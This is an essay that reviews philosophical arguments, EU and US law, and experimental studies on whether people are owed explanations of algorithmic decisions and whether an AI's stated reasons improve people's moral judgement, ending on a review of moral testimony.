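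Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, sees a danger in counterfactual explanations, which tell people what to change to get a different decision. Some American authorities already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. If parents were given counterfactuals showing how to keep their child, the advice might be to keep a cleaner house, stop drinking, get psychiatric treatment or move. The advice might make no sense to them, because a counterfactual does not include the reasons behind it, yet they would have little choice but to obey. The explanations would give parents more power to get what they want while also giving the state more power over how they live.

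The same could happen with the loan, but to a lesser degree, because the gardener can try another lender and refusing the advice would lose her a van rather than a child. Pamuk's objection is therefore strongest where a single institution controls something people cannot do without, which is also where Vaassen's argument for explanation is strongest. The best response is to give people the rule and its justification along with the counterfactual, so that they can object to the advice as well as follow it.

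### What deciders owe to equals

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, start from the person who decides. They borrow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea that a moral duty binds both sides equally. If the gardener tells a loan officer to judge her application on its merits, she must accept that the officer could demand the same of her if they swapped places. Both must be able to share the reasons that bind them. A machine cannot swap places with her, since it will never need a loan or fear being refused one.

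On this view, an officer who approves an opaque model's output without knowing the reasons for it has stopped acting as an agent and become the model's instrument. The only reason the officer can give for the decision is that the model recommended it. Explanations have moral value because they let the officer consider the reasons behind the output and adopt or reject them.

This seems too harsh on officers who can cite a model's good record, which is a real reason to rely on it. That record is a poor reason to give the gardener, though, because she can't dispute that the model was right about most other people, whereas she could dispute a claim about her winter income.

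The argument also depends on accurate explanations. If a feature attribution wrongly identifies the applicant's debts as the cause, the officer adopts a reason that played no part in the result. That might be acceptable if the officer reconsidered the application and found that the debts justified a refusal, but not if the officer merely copied the attribution into a letter.

Reciprocity requires the officer to give her the reasons in this case and a justification that the officer would accept in her position. The doctor owes the patient the same. A person can also complain that nobody gave their case proper thought, and Pamuk cites David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl on how algorithmic systems can fail to give people due consideration. The patient has this complaint even if a correct date would have left him in second place, because the hospital still passed him over without looking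 at his actual situation.

### A duty with exceptions

Explanation could instead be a duty that more important duties can override, as transparency is for Hayes. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, calls such a duty prima facie and argues that developers, the organisations that buy their systems, and regulators share it. In Cheon's view, they owe explanations to decision-makers, who need them to stay in control, and to decision subjects, who need them to know whether their trust is warranted.

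Kim and Routledge (2021) had already defended a right to explanation based on trust in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. Cheon adds that trust requires more than reliability. A trustworthy person is competent and also treats other people's reliance on them as a reason to act well. Software cannot treat reliance as a reason, so the gardener has to trust the whole arrangement of developers, bank staff and inspectors. Cheon thinks this trust is justified only if the model can be explained, since otherwise nobody can tell whether its decisions are fair.

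That last step is doubtful, since an inspector can test a model for bias without being able to explain it. A published audit could therefore provide some of what the gardener needs to trust the bank.

Robbins objects that explanations are useless to decision subjects, because an applicant who hears that her debts are too high for her income cannot judge whether the bank's limit is reasonable. Cheon replies that an explanation may be necessary without being sufficient. An applicant who works as a gardener may know nothing about lending, but she knows enough about her work to see that the bank has misinterpreted her winter income.

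The duty to explain can give way to accuracy in medical diagnosis, to speed in an emergency, and to privacy or fairness, though Cheon thinks the people affected must accept any such trade-off. The exceptions for speed and privacy apply to the patient waiting for a kidney. A donated kidney deteriorates within hours, so the surgeons cannot wait while someone writes to everyone on the list, but the hospital can still explain the decision the following week. Privacy is a more lasting obstacle, because a full comparison would reveal another patient's medical history. The hospital could give the patient his own figures and the general rule, and ask an independent doctor to confirm the comparison.

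### Making sense of a refusal

An explanation can matter even to people who don't intend to appeal or to change. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, describe hermeneutic harm, the pain of going a long time without being able to make sense of something that has happened. In one of their examples, an excellent candidate expects a company to give him either a job or a good reason for rejecting him. It rejects him, and when he asks why, he learns that its software weighed a massive number of data points in a way that nobody can describe.

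People make sense of an event by comparing it with what they expected of the world. If the two conflict, they can revise their view of the event or their expectations. The candidate might decide that he had misjudged his own application, or that hiring is random, but without any information he cannot decide between these explanations. Rebera and colleagues cite research on the relatives of murder victims in unsolved cases, whose grief lasted longer when the justice system limited what they could find out. A refused loan is far less serious, and Rebera and colleagues accept that many such harms are minor.

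More information does not always help the person a decision is about. In one hypothetical case, a bank refuses a business owner a loan and then sends her a huge data file. At a meeting, the bank's technical staff show her many of the model's features and weights, but they cannot say how any part of her application affected the result. The file is suitable for checking the model, but it does not help her understand the decision. She needs a plain account of why the bank refused her instead of accepting her.

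This argument supports giving reasons in the particular case, preferably in conversation, but it is less useful for showing what an explanation must contain. It cannot by itself support a right to the truth because, according to Rebera and colleagues, an account can help someone make sense of an event even if it is false. A kind doctor could tell the patient that he had been unlucky, and the patient might find peace in that while the wrong date stayed in his file.

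Requiring institutions to prevent all such pain would also be unreasonable, because some people will never accept a refusal, and human panels leave applicants baffled too. A reasonable duty is to avoid making the pain worse, for example by having someone available to answer questions.

### Whether there is a right at all

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. They consider explanations of single decisions, of whole systems, and those based on public reason, the idea that citizens are owed reasons they could all accept. In their view, each is superfluous, impossible to get, or a worse way than the alternatives to secure what people want from it. They also think it is arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. They grant that sometimes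 only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to justify a right.

They have a good case about the gardener. If the bank's rule is unfair to seasonal workers, a regulator who tests it on thousands of applications can fix the problem for all of them, and few gardeners have time to argue with a bank. The patient's case is harder for them to answer. The hospital could compare its records with the dialysis clinic's, but if the clinic copied the same wrong date, the patient is the only person sure to notice. Rarity is also a weak argument against a right, since defendants should be able to appeal even if most convictions are sound.

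Walmsley tentatively proposes that when nobody can understand a system, people should at least be able to contest its outputs. Contestability means being able, in practice, to challenge a decision and have it changed. Developers could build it into a model's training, and organisations into their procedures. He gives two examples of people correcting a system because of its outputs. Google Translate used to translate gender-neutral Turkish sentences as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse", and it now offers more than one translation. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing words associated with women.

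In both examples, people could compare many outputs, but a woman rejected by Amazon's tool could not. Vredenburgh observes that an explanation and an appeals process are useless without each other, because people need both a way to appeal and enough information to tell whether they should. GOV-1 is another problem for Walmsley, because its rejected candidates can get a second assessment but still cannot plan.

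Being able to contest a decision can replace understanding it when the facts behind it are wrong. If the hospital sends the patient a copy of his record each year, he can have the date corrected before a kidney arrives. An officer with the authority to overrule the model could read the gardener's accounts and make a fresh decision, and she would have her van without learning why the model refused her.

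Neither procedure lets anyone dispute the values in the system. To allow this, Pamuk proposes justifying the whole system in terms the public can understand and by standards that people have settled politically. The hospital would have to defend how it weighs waiting time against expected benefit, as well as the patient's position on one list. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) similarly criticizes most current explanations for only describing how a system works.

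### European law in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the European Union. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions, and Article 15 lets people ask about them. All three articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

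Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Only Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached.

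In 2022, Vaassen complained that an organisation could escape these duties by involving a person in some minimal way. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency, which knew how the score worked, would have had no duty to explain it, and the bank would not have known enough to do so.

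In February 2025, the court addressed what the explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

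The words "actually applied" set a strict standard. A plausible explanation from LIME or SHAP would not meet it if the model had worked differently, so a company whose model nobody can explain may be unable to comply.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. People can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring.

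Awkwardly, Article 86 applies before the main rules for high-risk systems. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, under its article on *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 86 is not on the list of postponed provisions, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the dates of obligations the amendments do not address stay the same.

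So Article 86 already formally applies, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until they take effect. Older systems may remain exempt for longer, since the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports a warning from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

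### Where the law and the moral arguments differ

If the gardener lives in the EU, her best claim is under the GDPR. The bank's model decided her case, so she can ask how it used her data and have a person review the refusal. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the bank would probably have to mention the three-month test. Vredenburgh and Pamuk would also want the bank to argue that the test was fair to seasonal workers, and Vaassen would want it to publish the test for people still deciding whether to apply, but the bank would not have to do either.

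In the United States, the bank would have to give her its principal reasons for refusing her, whether a person or a model made the decision, although it could wait for her to ask. Regulation B, which sets out this duty, does not let a lender say only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But its official commentary allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Her letter might therefore list "income" without mentioning the winter. That would be a reason in her case, but with too little detail to help her plan or object.

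European law sometimes requires more than the moral arguments do. Vredenburgh's right to explanation does not apply when little is at stake, so it may not cover a phone contract worth €10 a month. She would also accept a rough general rule, whereas the court requires an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied. Karlan and Kugelberg would presumably consider much of what the law requires unnecessary.

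The patient's position is less certain. A doctor made the final decision, so Article 22 applies only if a court extends the reasoning in SCHUFA to doctors who draw strongly on a ranking. Article 86 would cover the ranker if it counted as an Annex III system for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but not if it were high-risk only as a medical device. No provision requires the hospital to justify to him its trade-off between waiting time and benefit, or to find him a caseworker. Under the GDPR, he can still ask for a copy of his personal data, which would include his dialysis start date, and have mistakes corrected.

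## Do explanations improve the moral judgements of people advised by machines?

Explanations also go to people who have to decide what to do with a machine's advice, such as the doctor with the kidney ranking or someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague. An explanation could help them use good advice and reject bad advice, but it could also make bad advice easier to accept.

Experiments on moral advice use "transparency" for three kinds of information: that the adviser is a machine, how its makers built it, and what reasons it gives for a particular piece of advice. People can have any one of these without the others. For example, they can read a chatbot's reasons without knowing that a chatbot wrote them.

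### Knowing that the adviser is a machine

People say they distrust machines on moral questions. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies in which Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) asked 2,604 people about human and artificial moral advisers. Participants trusted the humans more, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted either kind of adviser less if it recommended harming some people for the greater good, and they expected machines to recommend this more often. Even participants who agreed with a machine's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human.

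This distrust does not seem to stop people from following a machine's advice. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, gave 1,817 people a chance to lie for money. Each person rolled a die in private and reported the result, and one in ten received 50 pence for every point they reported. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but honest reports would average about 3.5.

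Most participants first read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Either another participant had written it or the researchers had generated it with GPT-J, an early language model. Some participants knew the source of their advice, while others knew only that the two sources were equally likely.

| What participants read | Average report |
|---|---|
| No advice | 3.98 |
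| AI advice to be honest, source hidden | 4.00 |
| AI advice to lie, source hidden | 4.59 |
| AI advice to lie, source disclosed | 4.61 |

A machine's advice to lie raised the average report by about 15% when the source was hidden and 16% when it was not, so disclosing the source did not reduce the effect. Human advice to lie had almost the same effect, with an average report of 4.58 when the source was hidden. Participants who did not know the source guessed it correctly 401 times out of 803, no better than chance.

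Advice to be honest had no measurable effect. One likely reason is that people tempted to lie welcome an excuse. Among participants who knew the source of the advice, those advised to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable (41 on a 100-point scale) than did those advised to be honest (28).

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested the same kind of label on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. The 189 British participants read advice that favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

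Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as the more reliable adviser, but the adviser's label made no significant difference to their answers, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, a survey in which doctors say they distrust the kidney ranker would be poor evidence that they ignore it.

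### Knowing how the adviser was made

A label gives people little information about quality, so they might need to know what the machine learned from. In *Zombies in the Loop*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) ran three studies in which 1,593 Americans had to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some imagined hiring one of them, some choosing whose firm to raid, and some filling the next place on a waiting list for donated kidneys. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable, and they rated their leaning from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger).

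The table shows how far apart the two kinds of advice put people's answers.

| Adviser | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 |
| Algorithm that imitates impartial humans | 12.8 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 |
| Algorithm that imitates convicted criminals | 17.5 |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 |

Participants followed an algorithm that copied the judgements of convicted criminals about as much as they followed an impartial person, but they practically ignored advice from a convicted criminal. When the algorithm approved of favouring the friend, 36% leaned towards the friend, compared with 15% when it disapproved. When the advice came from the human criminal, the figures were 27% and 28%.

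The participants may have had a better reason for this than carelessness, such as assuming that nobody would offer them a moral adviser built on criminals' judgements without checking it first. The comparison between the algorithm and the human criminal is also imperfect, because the researchers tested the human criminal later and on a group with many more men. But the gap remained when they adjusted for sex, age and several other differences.

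In the kidney scenario, advice from the algorithm with an unknown basis made little difference, perhaps because people are more careful with organs than with jobs. However, the other algorithms did influence decisions about kidneys, and only about 100 people saw the version with the unknown basis, so the result could also be due to chance.

About three quarters of the participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, but more than half thought most other participants would have judged differently without it. A hospital therefore cannot find out by asking its doctors whether a model sways them.

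People also seem to give little weight to an adviser's record. In a second experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half of them useful answers and the rest silly ones. One person who asked about lazy teammates was told that daily interpretive dance would help. Participants noticed the difference, rating the useful version at 38 and the silly one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50.

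Everyone then read the same prepared advice about the laptop or a used car. Selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version people had used. If people were weighing the arguments, they were right to ignore the adviser's record, because the prepared advice was sensible and a bad adviser can still make a good argument. But they should then have found advice with good arguments more convincing than advice with none.

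### Seeing the adviser's reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this with a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. The 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing, with either several sentences of argument or none. Some knew ChatGPT had written the advice, while others thought it came from a human moral adviser. The table shows how many then judged it right to push.

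| Adviser and advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, do not push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser, do not push | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice strongly affected people's judgements, but adding reasons made little difference. In three of the four rows, the advice was slightly more effective without reasons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 170 people in each of the two groups that ChatGPT advised to push, the margin of error on the gap between 70% and 77% is about nine points. Reasons could have weakened the advice or had no effect, but they are unlikely to have strengthened it by more than two or three points.

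Participants noticed the reasons ChatGPT gave. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated its advice 3.95 for plausibility when it included reasons and 3.29 when it did not, yet they followed both about equally. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that settles it. The published version, *Justification optional*, states this more cautiously.

They also suspect that people decide first and find the advice plausible afterwards. People who followed reasoned advice rated its plausibility 4.31 if they thought ChatGPT had written it and 3.79 if they thought a moral adviser had. On this account, ChatGPT's followers knew that it had no moral authority and compensated by finding its argument more plausible. A simpler explanation is that people expect a computer to be logical, so the same words seem more logical to them. Participants rated the advice after deciding,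 so the ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far either recommendation moved people from what they would have thought alone. The arguments contained almost nothing new, because anyone facing this dilemma can already see that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing someone off a bridge is killing.

In a third experiment, Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas and added absurd reasons to the comparison. Their 663 participants answered a question, chatted with the useful version of AdviceAI and then saw its recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read good reasons for it. Another read a neutral restatement of the problem, which kept the length similar. The last group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sell for only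 $200.

A recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.94 points towards the selfish option, while one with nonsensical reasons moved them 6.93 points the other way. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none. However, the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, so they may have made the recommendation slightly more persuasive.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. Moral deference means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. This account fits the data well, since the absurd reasons alerted people to a problem with the advice, while the good ones only confirmed that it seemed good enough.

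But the comparison has a weakness similar to that of the trolley experiment. Both groups saw the main reason to break the promise, the extra $100, because the neutral restatement also mentioned that the laptop could sell for $300 online. The result shows that elaborating on a reason people already have adds little. It doesn't show that they would ignore a reason they had missed. If a user hadn't realized that a colleague's faked safety checks put customers at risk, a chatbot that pointed this out could have much more influence.

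### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) report in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* that reasons made a large difference. They tested 165 people in Moscow at the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank. Everyone answered 18 moral dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, and a control group did so without hearing anyone else's answers.

Another group answered on a video call with six actors posing as participants. Two further groups heard a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, but a researcher was playing recordings. One of these groups heard only the voice's answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of moral philosophy, such as a remark about minimising harm. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the researchers had the actors or the voice give an answer that most people would reject.

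The group that heard the AI's reasons conformed more than the group that heard only its answers, by an average of 0.80 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large effect. The researchers found no significant difference in conformity between the group that heard reasons and the group that faced the six actors. Participants also wrote their answers down, and 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones among those who faced the actors, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI's reasons. People seem to have gone along with the actors to avoid embarrassment, and seem not to have felt that pressure with the AI.

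However, the paper measures conformity inconsistently, which is a serious problem. In one place, it defines conformity as the share of answers that matched the unpopular choices. But the reported results use the average distance from "predicted" answers that the researchers derived from the control group, and count a smaller distance as more conformity. If the predicted answers were the control group's own, a smaller distance would mean that people had resisted the voice. The researchers probably meant the reverse of the control group's answers, but the description does not make this clear.

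If the result is sound, differences between the experiments could explain why reasons mattered only in Moscow. In the trolley experiment, 77% approved of pushing when ChatGPT recommended it and 23% when ChatGPT recommended against it, so the advice was very persuasive even without reasons, which left little for them to add. In Moscow, the voice gave a series of strange answers, and people who heard no reasons often concluded that the AI was badly trained. Some of those who heard reasons thought it knew the rules of ethics. The reasons may have convinced them that the machine was working properly, just as the nonsense about laptops convinced people that AdviceAI was malfunctioning.

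The task and setting also differed. Krügel and colleagues recorded one yes-or-no judgement, and Landes and colleagues recorded movement on a slider. In both studies, people read alone at a computer. The participants in Moscow answered aloud, repeatedly, right after hearing a voice. Each experimental group had only about 40 people. A useful follow-up would have the voice give scholarly-sounding reasons that have nothing to do with the dilemma. If those worked equally well, people would be responding to how an argument sounds rather than to its content.

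### Who chooses to read an explanation

In all these experiments, people saw the reasons whether they wanted them or not. In ordinary use, people often have to click a link to see an explanation. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asked who would do so.

The first experiment had 393 participants. Each considered an unavoidable accident involving a driverless car, which would either kill people (the moral case) or only damage property. Participants said what the car should do, saw what an AI had decided, and could then click to read a fuller explanation. In the moral case 85% clicked, compared with 88% in the property case, which is not a significant difference.

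These averages hide a difference that depends on whether the AI had agreed with the participant.

| AI's decision | Property damage | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the participant | 84% | 88% |
| Disagreed with the participant | 91% | 77% |

People were keen to find out why the AI had disagreed with them when only property was at stake, but less keen when lives were at stake. The 77% is uncertain because only 50 people faced a moral case and disagreed with the AI. People expected to feel more anxious about reading a moral explanation, but this expectation did not explain who avoided reading one. Curiosity was a much better predictor, and in moral cases people were less curious about a decision they disagreed with.

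A second experiment, with 492 participants, balanced how often the AI agreed and disagreed with them in each kind of case. People who wanted to reach an accurate view were more likely to ask for the explanation. Those who wanted to protect their existing view were less likely to, particularly when the AI had disagreed with them.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on explanations as a safeguard, because a doctor who disagrees with the model has the most to learn from its reasons, or the most need to find the flaw in them. About three quarters of people still clicked to see the explanation, but the rate could be much lower in practice. Participants had to wait a minute and a half whether they read it or not, so reading took no extra time, whereas a doctor allocating a kidney has other work to do. A click also does not show that someone read the explanation carefully.

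### Reasons in a task with a measure of quality

Research outside morality has gone further in testing whether explanations improve decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 competition entries. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), describes the entries as proposals for making health care more equal around the world, and the screeners as 72 experts and 156 community members.

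Some screeners worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to choose what it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI did better than those working alone. Those who saw rationales followed the AI more than those who saw bare recommendations, but their decisions were no better. They may also have rejected more of the unusual ideas with high potential.

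The screeners were most likely to follow a rationale that was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Hüholt cites similar findings from other tasks. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that even explanations with no real content could make a system seem more trustworthy. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

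Reasons increased compliance here but not in the trolley experiment, perhaps because the tasks require different amounts of reading. A trolley dilemma fits in a paragraph, but a competition entry is long, and screeners can rely on a tidy rationale instead of reading the entry closely. The kidney doctor is more like the screeners, since each patient has a thick file and the model's summary is short. If this explanation is right, a good summary may discourage the doctor from checking the file, which might contain the wrong dialysis date.

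### How to test for better judgement

None of the experiments on moral advice shows that explanations improved anyone's moral judgement, and most could not have shown it because they had no clear standard for what counts as an improvement. When ChatGPT persuades someone to approve of pushing the stranger, a utilitarian may think that person's judgement has improved, but a follower of Kant, who forbids using a person merely as a means, will think it has worsened. The die-rolling experiment had a clear standard, because lying for money is wrong, but it measured behaviour rather than judgement and did not compare advice with and without reasons.

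A better experiment would include both good and bad advice and measure whether people could tell them apart. A simple score is

discrimination = (share of good advice followed) − (share of bad advice followed).

Suppose that half of the advice is good and that three versions of an adviser produce these invented results.

| What people see | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
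|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% |
| Fluent reasons | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 55% |
| Reasons that are easy to check | 85% | 40% | 45 points | 72.5% |

The fluent reasons led to the worst decisions, even though people followed that adviser most often, 85% of the time. The reasons that people could check were the most useful, although they were the least persuasive overall. The fluent reasons would therefore have ranked first in an experiment that measured only persuasion.

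It is hard to find moral cases in which people agree on what good advice would be. Researchers could write cases where one easily missed fact decides the answer for almost everyone. A colleague's record might look merely untidy until the reader notices the faked safety checks, or a patient's low rank might depend on a date that the file contradicts. An independent panel would read the full facts and confirm the answer, and the researchers would drop any case on which the panel disagreed. The bad advice would miss the crucial fact or get it wrong, but its reasons would be as fluent as those for the good advice.

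Participants would first judge each case alone. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of four groups:

- No advice, but a second chance to think.
- A recommendation only.
- A recommendation with reasons.
- The considerations on both sides, with no recommendation.

The last group helps show whether people learn from the reasons or just follow the recommendation. If its members improved as much as people who saw both the reasons and a recommendation, the recommendation would be unnecessary. Half of the people in the third group should have to click to see the reasons, and the analysis should count everyone who had that option, including those who never clicked. Otherwise the results would cover only people curious enough to click.

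Contested cases need a different measure, because no panel could supply the answers. Researchers could give people the tests they already use on language models, such as reordering the facts or changing one that matters. They could also show people the strongest argument against their view and ask whether it changes their minds. These tests would not prove a judgement right, but people whose answers depended less on the order of the facts would be judging better in at least one respect.

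A week or two later, all participants should judge new cases without an adviser. Those who had understood why faked safety checks matter should be quicker to spot falsified expense claims or a forged inspection. Those who had only followed the recommendation would be no quicker, and might do worse than the group that had practised alone.

The test would need more people than most of these studies had. If each person made one decision, it would need nearly 400 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 50% to 60%. Having each person make several decisions would reduce that number. At least some participants should be doctors working with realistic files under time pressure, because members of the public who spend a few minutes on a trolley problem may use an explanation differently. Some of the advice should also be given in conversation, because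 people can question a chatbot's reasons, and most of these experiments gave them only a fixed passage to read.

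## Should anyone accept a machine's moral advice without understanding the reasons?

A woman's father has fallen twice at home this year. He wants to stay there, and she once promised him he would never have to live in a care home. She looks after him every day on top of her job, sleeps badly and has started to lose her temper with him. She describes all this to a chatbot, which recommends moving him into a care home. She trusts the chatbot, so she accepts its advice without asking why it might be right. The experiments on persuasion suggest that many people would do the same. Philosophers disagree about whether she has made a mistake.

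### Seeing the reasons for oneself

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes without reasons. Nobody objects if the daughter takes a nurse's word for how likely another fall is, or talks the problem over with a friend and weighs what the friend says. The objection is to taking someone's word for what is right:

1. Ideally, people do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
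2. To act for those reasons, a person has to grasp them.
3. Pure moral testimony does not give anyone that grasp.
4. So a person who acts on pure moral testimony falls short of the ideal, even if the advice is correct.

Hills calls this grasp moral understanding and describes it as a set of abilities. Suppose the father should move because he is no longer safe alone, and because he feared a care home only for its loneliness and is already lonely in his own house. If his daughter understood this, she could follow someone else's explanation of why he should move and give one in her own words. She could draw the conclusion from these facts and, given the conclusion, identify the facts that support it. She could also do both in a similar case, such as an aunt who falls just as often but has close friends next door. These abilities take practice, so an adviser cannot pass them on by stating a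 conclusion.

The ideal owes much to Kant, who compared two shopkeepers. Both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, but only the first one's honesty has moral worth. Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who gives the right change because someone said it was the right thing to do. This shopkeeper may mean well, but is not responding to what makes honesty right.

Julia Markovits objects that testimony can itself be a good reason. A patient who takes a medicine because a competent doctor recommended it acts for a good reason without knowing any pharmacology. Hills replies that the doctor still has expertise the patient lacks, and that a moral adviser likewise has expertise that someone who merely follows the advice lacks. The adviser does seem to deserve more admiration. But the father would probably care more that his daughter's decision is correct than that she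 deserves full credit for it. He benefits from her understanding mainly because she will face more decisions, about his medical treatment and his money, that this advice does not cover.

### Finding a moral expert

The daughter also needs some reason to think that the adviser judges better than she does. She could check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather. But *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes Sarah McGrath, who writes that contested moral questions have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". Academic training does not solve the problem, because moral philosophers have examined these questions closely and still disagree. If it is reasonable to defer only to a better judge, and nobody can tell who the better judges are on contested moral questions, then nobody has good grounds for deferring on them.

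McGrath (2023) adds that people judge each other's moral reliability largely by how often they agree. The daughter would therefore tend to trust a chatbot that had agreed with her before, which is a poor way to find an adviser who can correct her. McGrath still thinks that another person's moral view can sometimes be a good reason to adopt it, even if that person knows no more of the facts.

Sherman replies that people can sometimes recognise a bad judge without being able to identify an expert. As McGrath accepts, abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral views. People can also have this kind of evidence that their own moral views are distorted.

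### When deferring looks right

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on others is no more of a problem in morality than elsewhere. In one example, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in their class, and Susan cannot tell whether this is teasing or bullying. She knows she tends to make excuses for her friends, but if she tries to correct for this, she may overreact to harmless jokes. So she asks someone else and accepts the answer. Thinking it over again could make things worse, because she might talk herself out of an answer she doesn't like.

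Other people have good reason to defer because they are less perceptive. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it in subtle cases, sometimes even after women have explained it to him. Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

Sliwa argues that when moral deference seems wrong, something other than the deference is at fault. A man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. It is alarming that he has to ask, but he is right to accept the answer. A woman who always asks her mother what to do, so that she can blame her mother later, is avoiding responsibility. If someone takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, the problem is that an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. An art collector faces the same problem if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet.

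Hills and Sliwa disagree less than they seem to. Hills thinks deference is usually second best, but she accepts that people whose judgement is too biased or flawed may be right to defer. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with deference as such, but she rules it out on controversial questions.

The daughter has reason to distrust her own judgement, because moving her father would make her life much easier. But sensible people disagree about how much weight his safety should have against her promise, so even on Sliwa's view she should not rely on one adviser's word to settle that question. She could more reasonably take someone's word on a less disputed point, for example that she does not owe her father care that is making them both ill.

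### What changes with a machine

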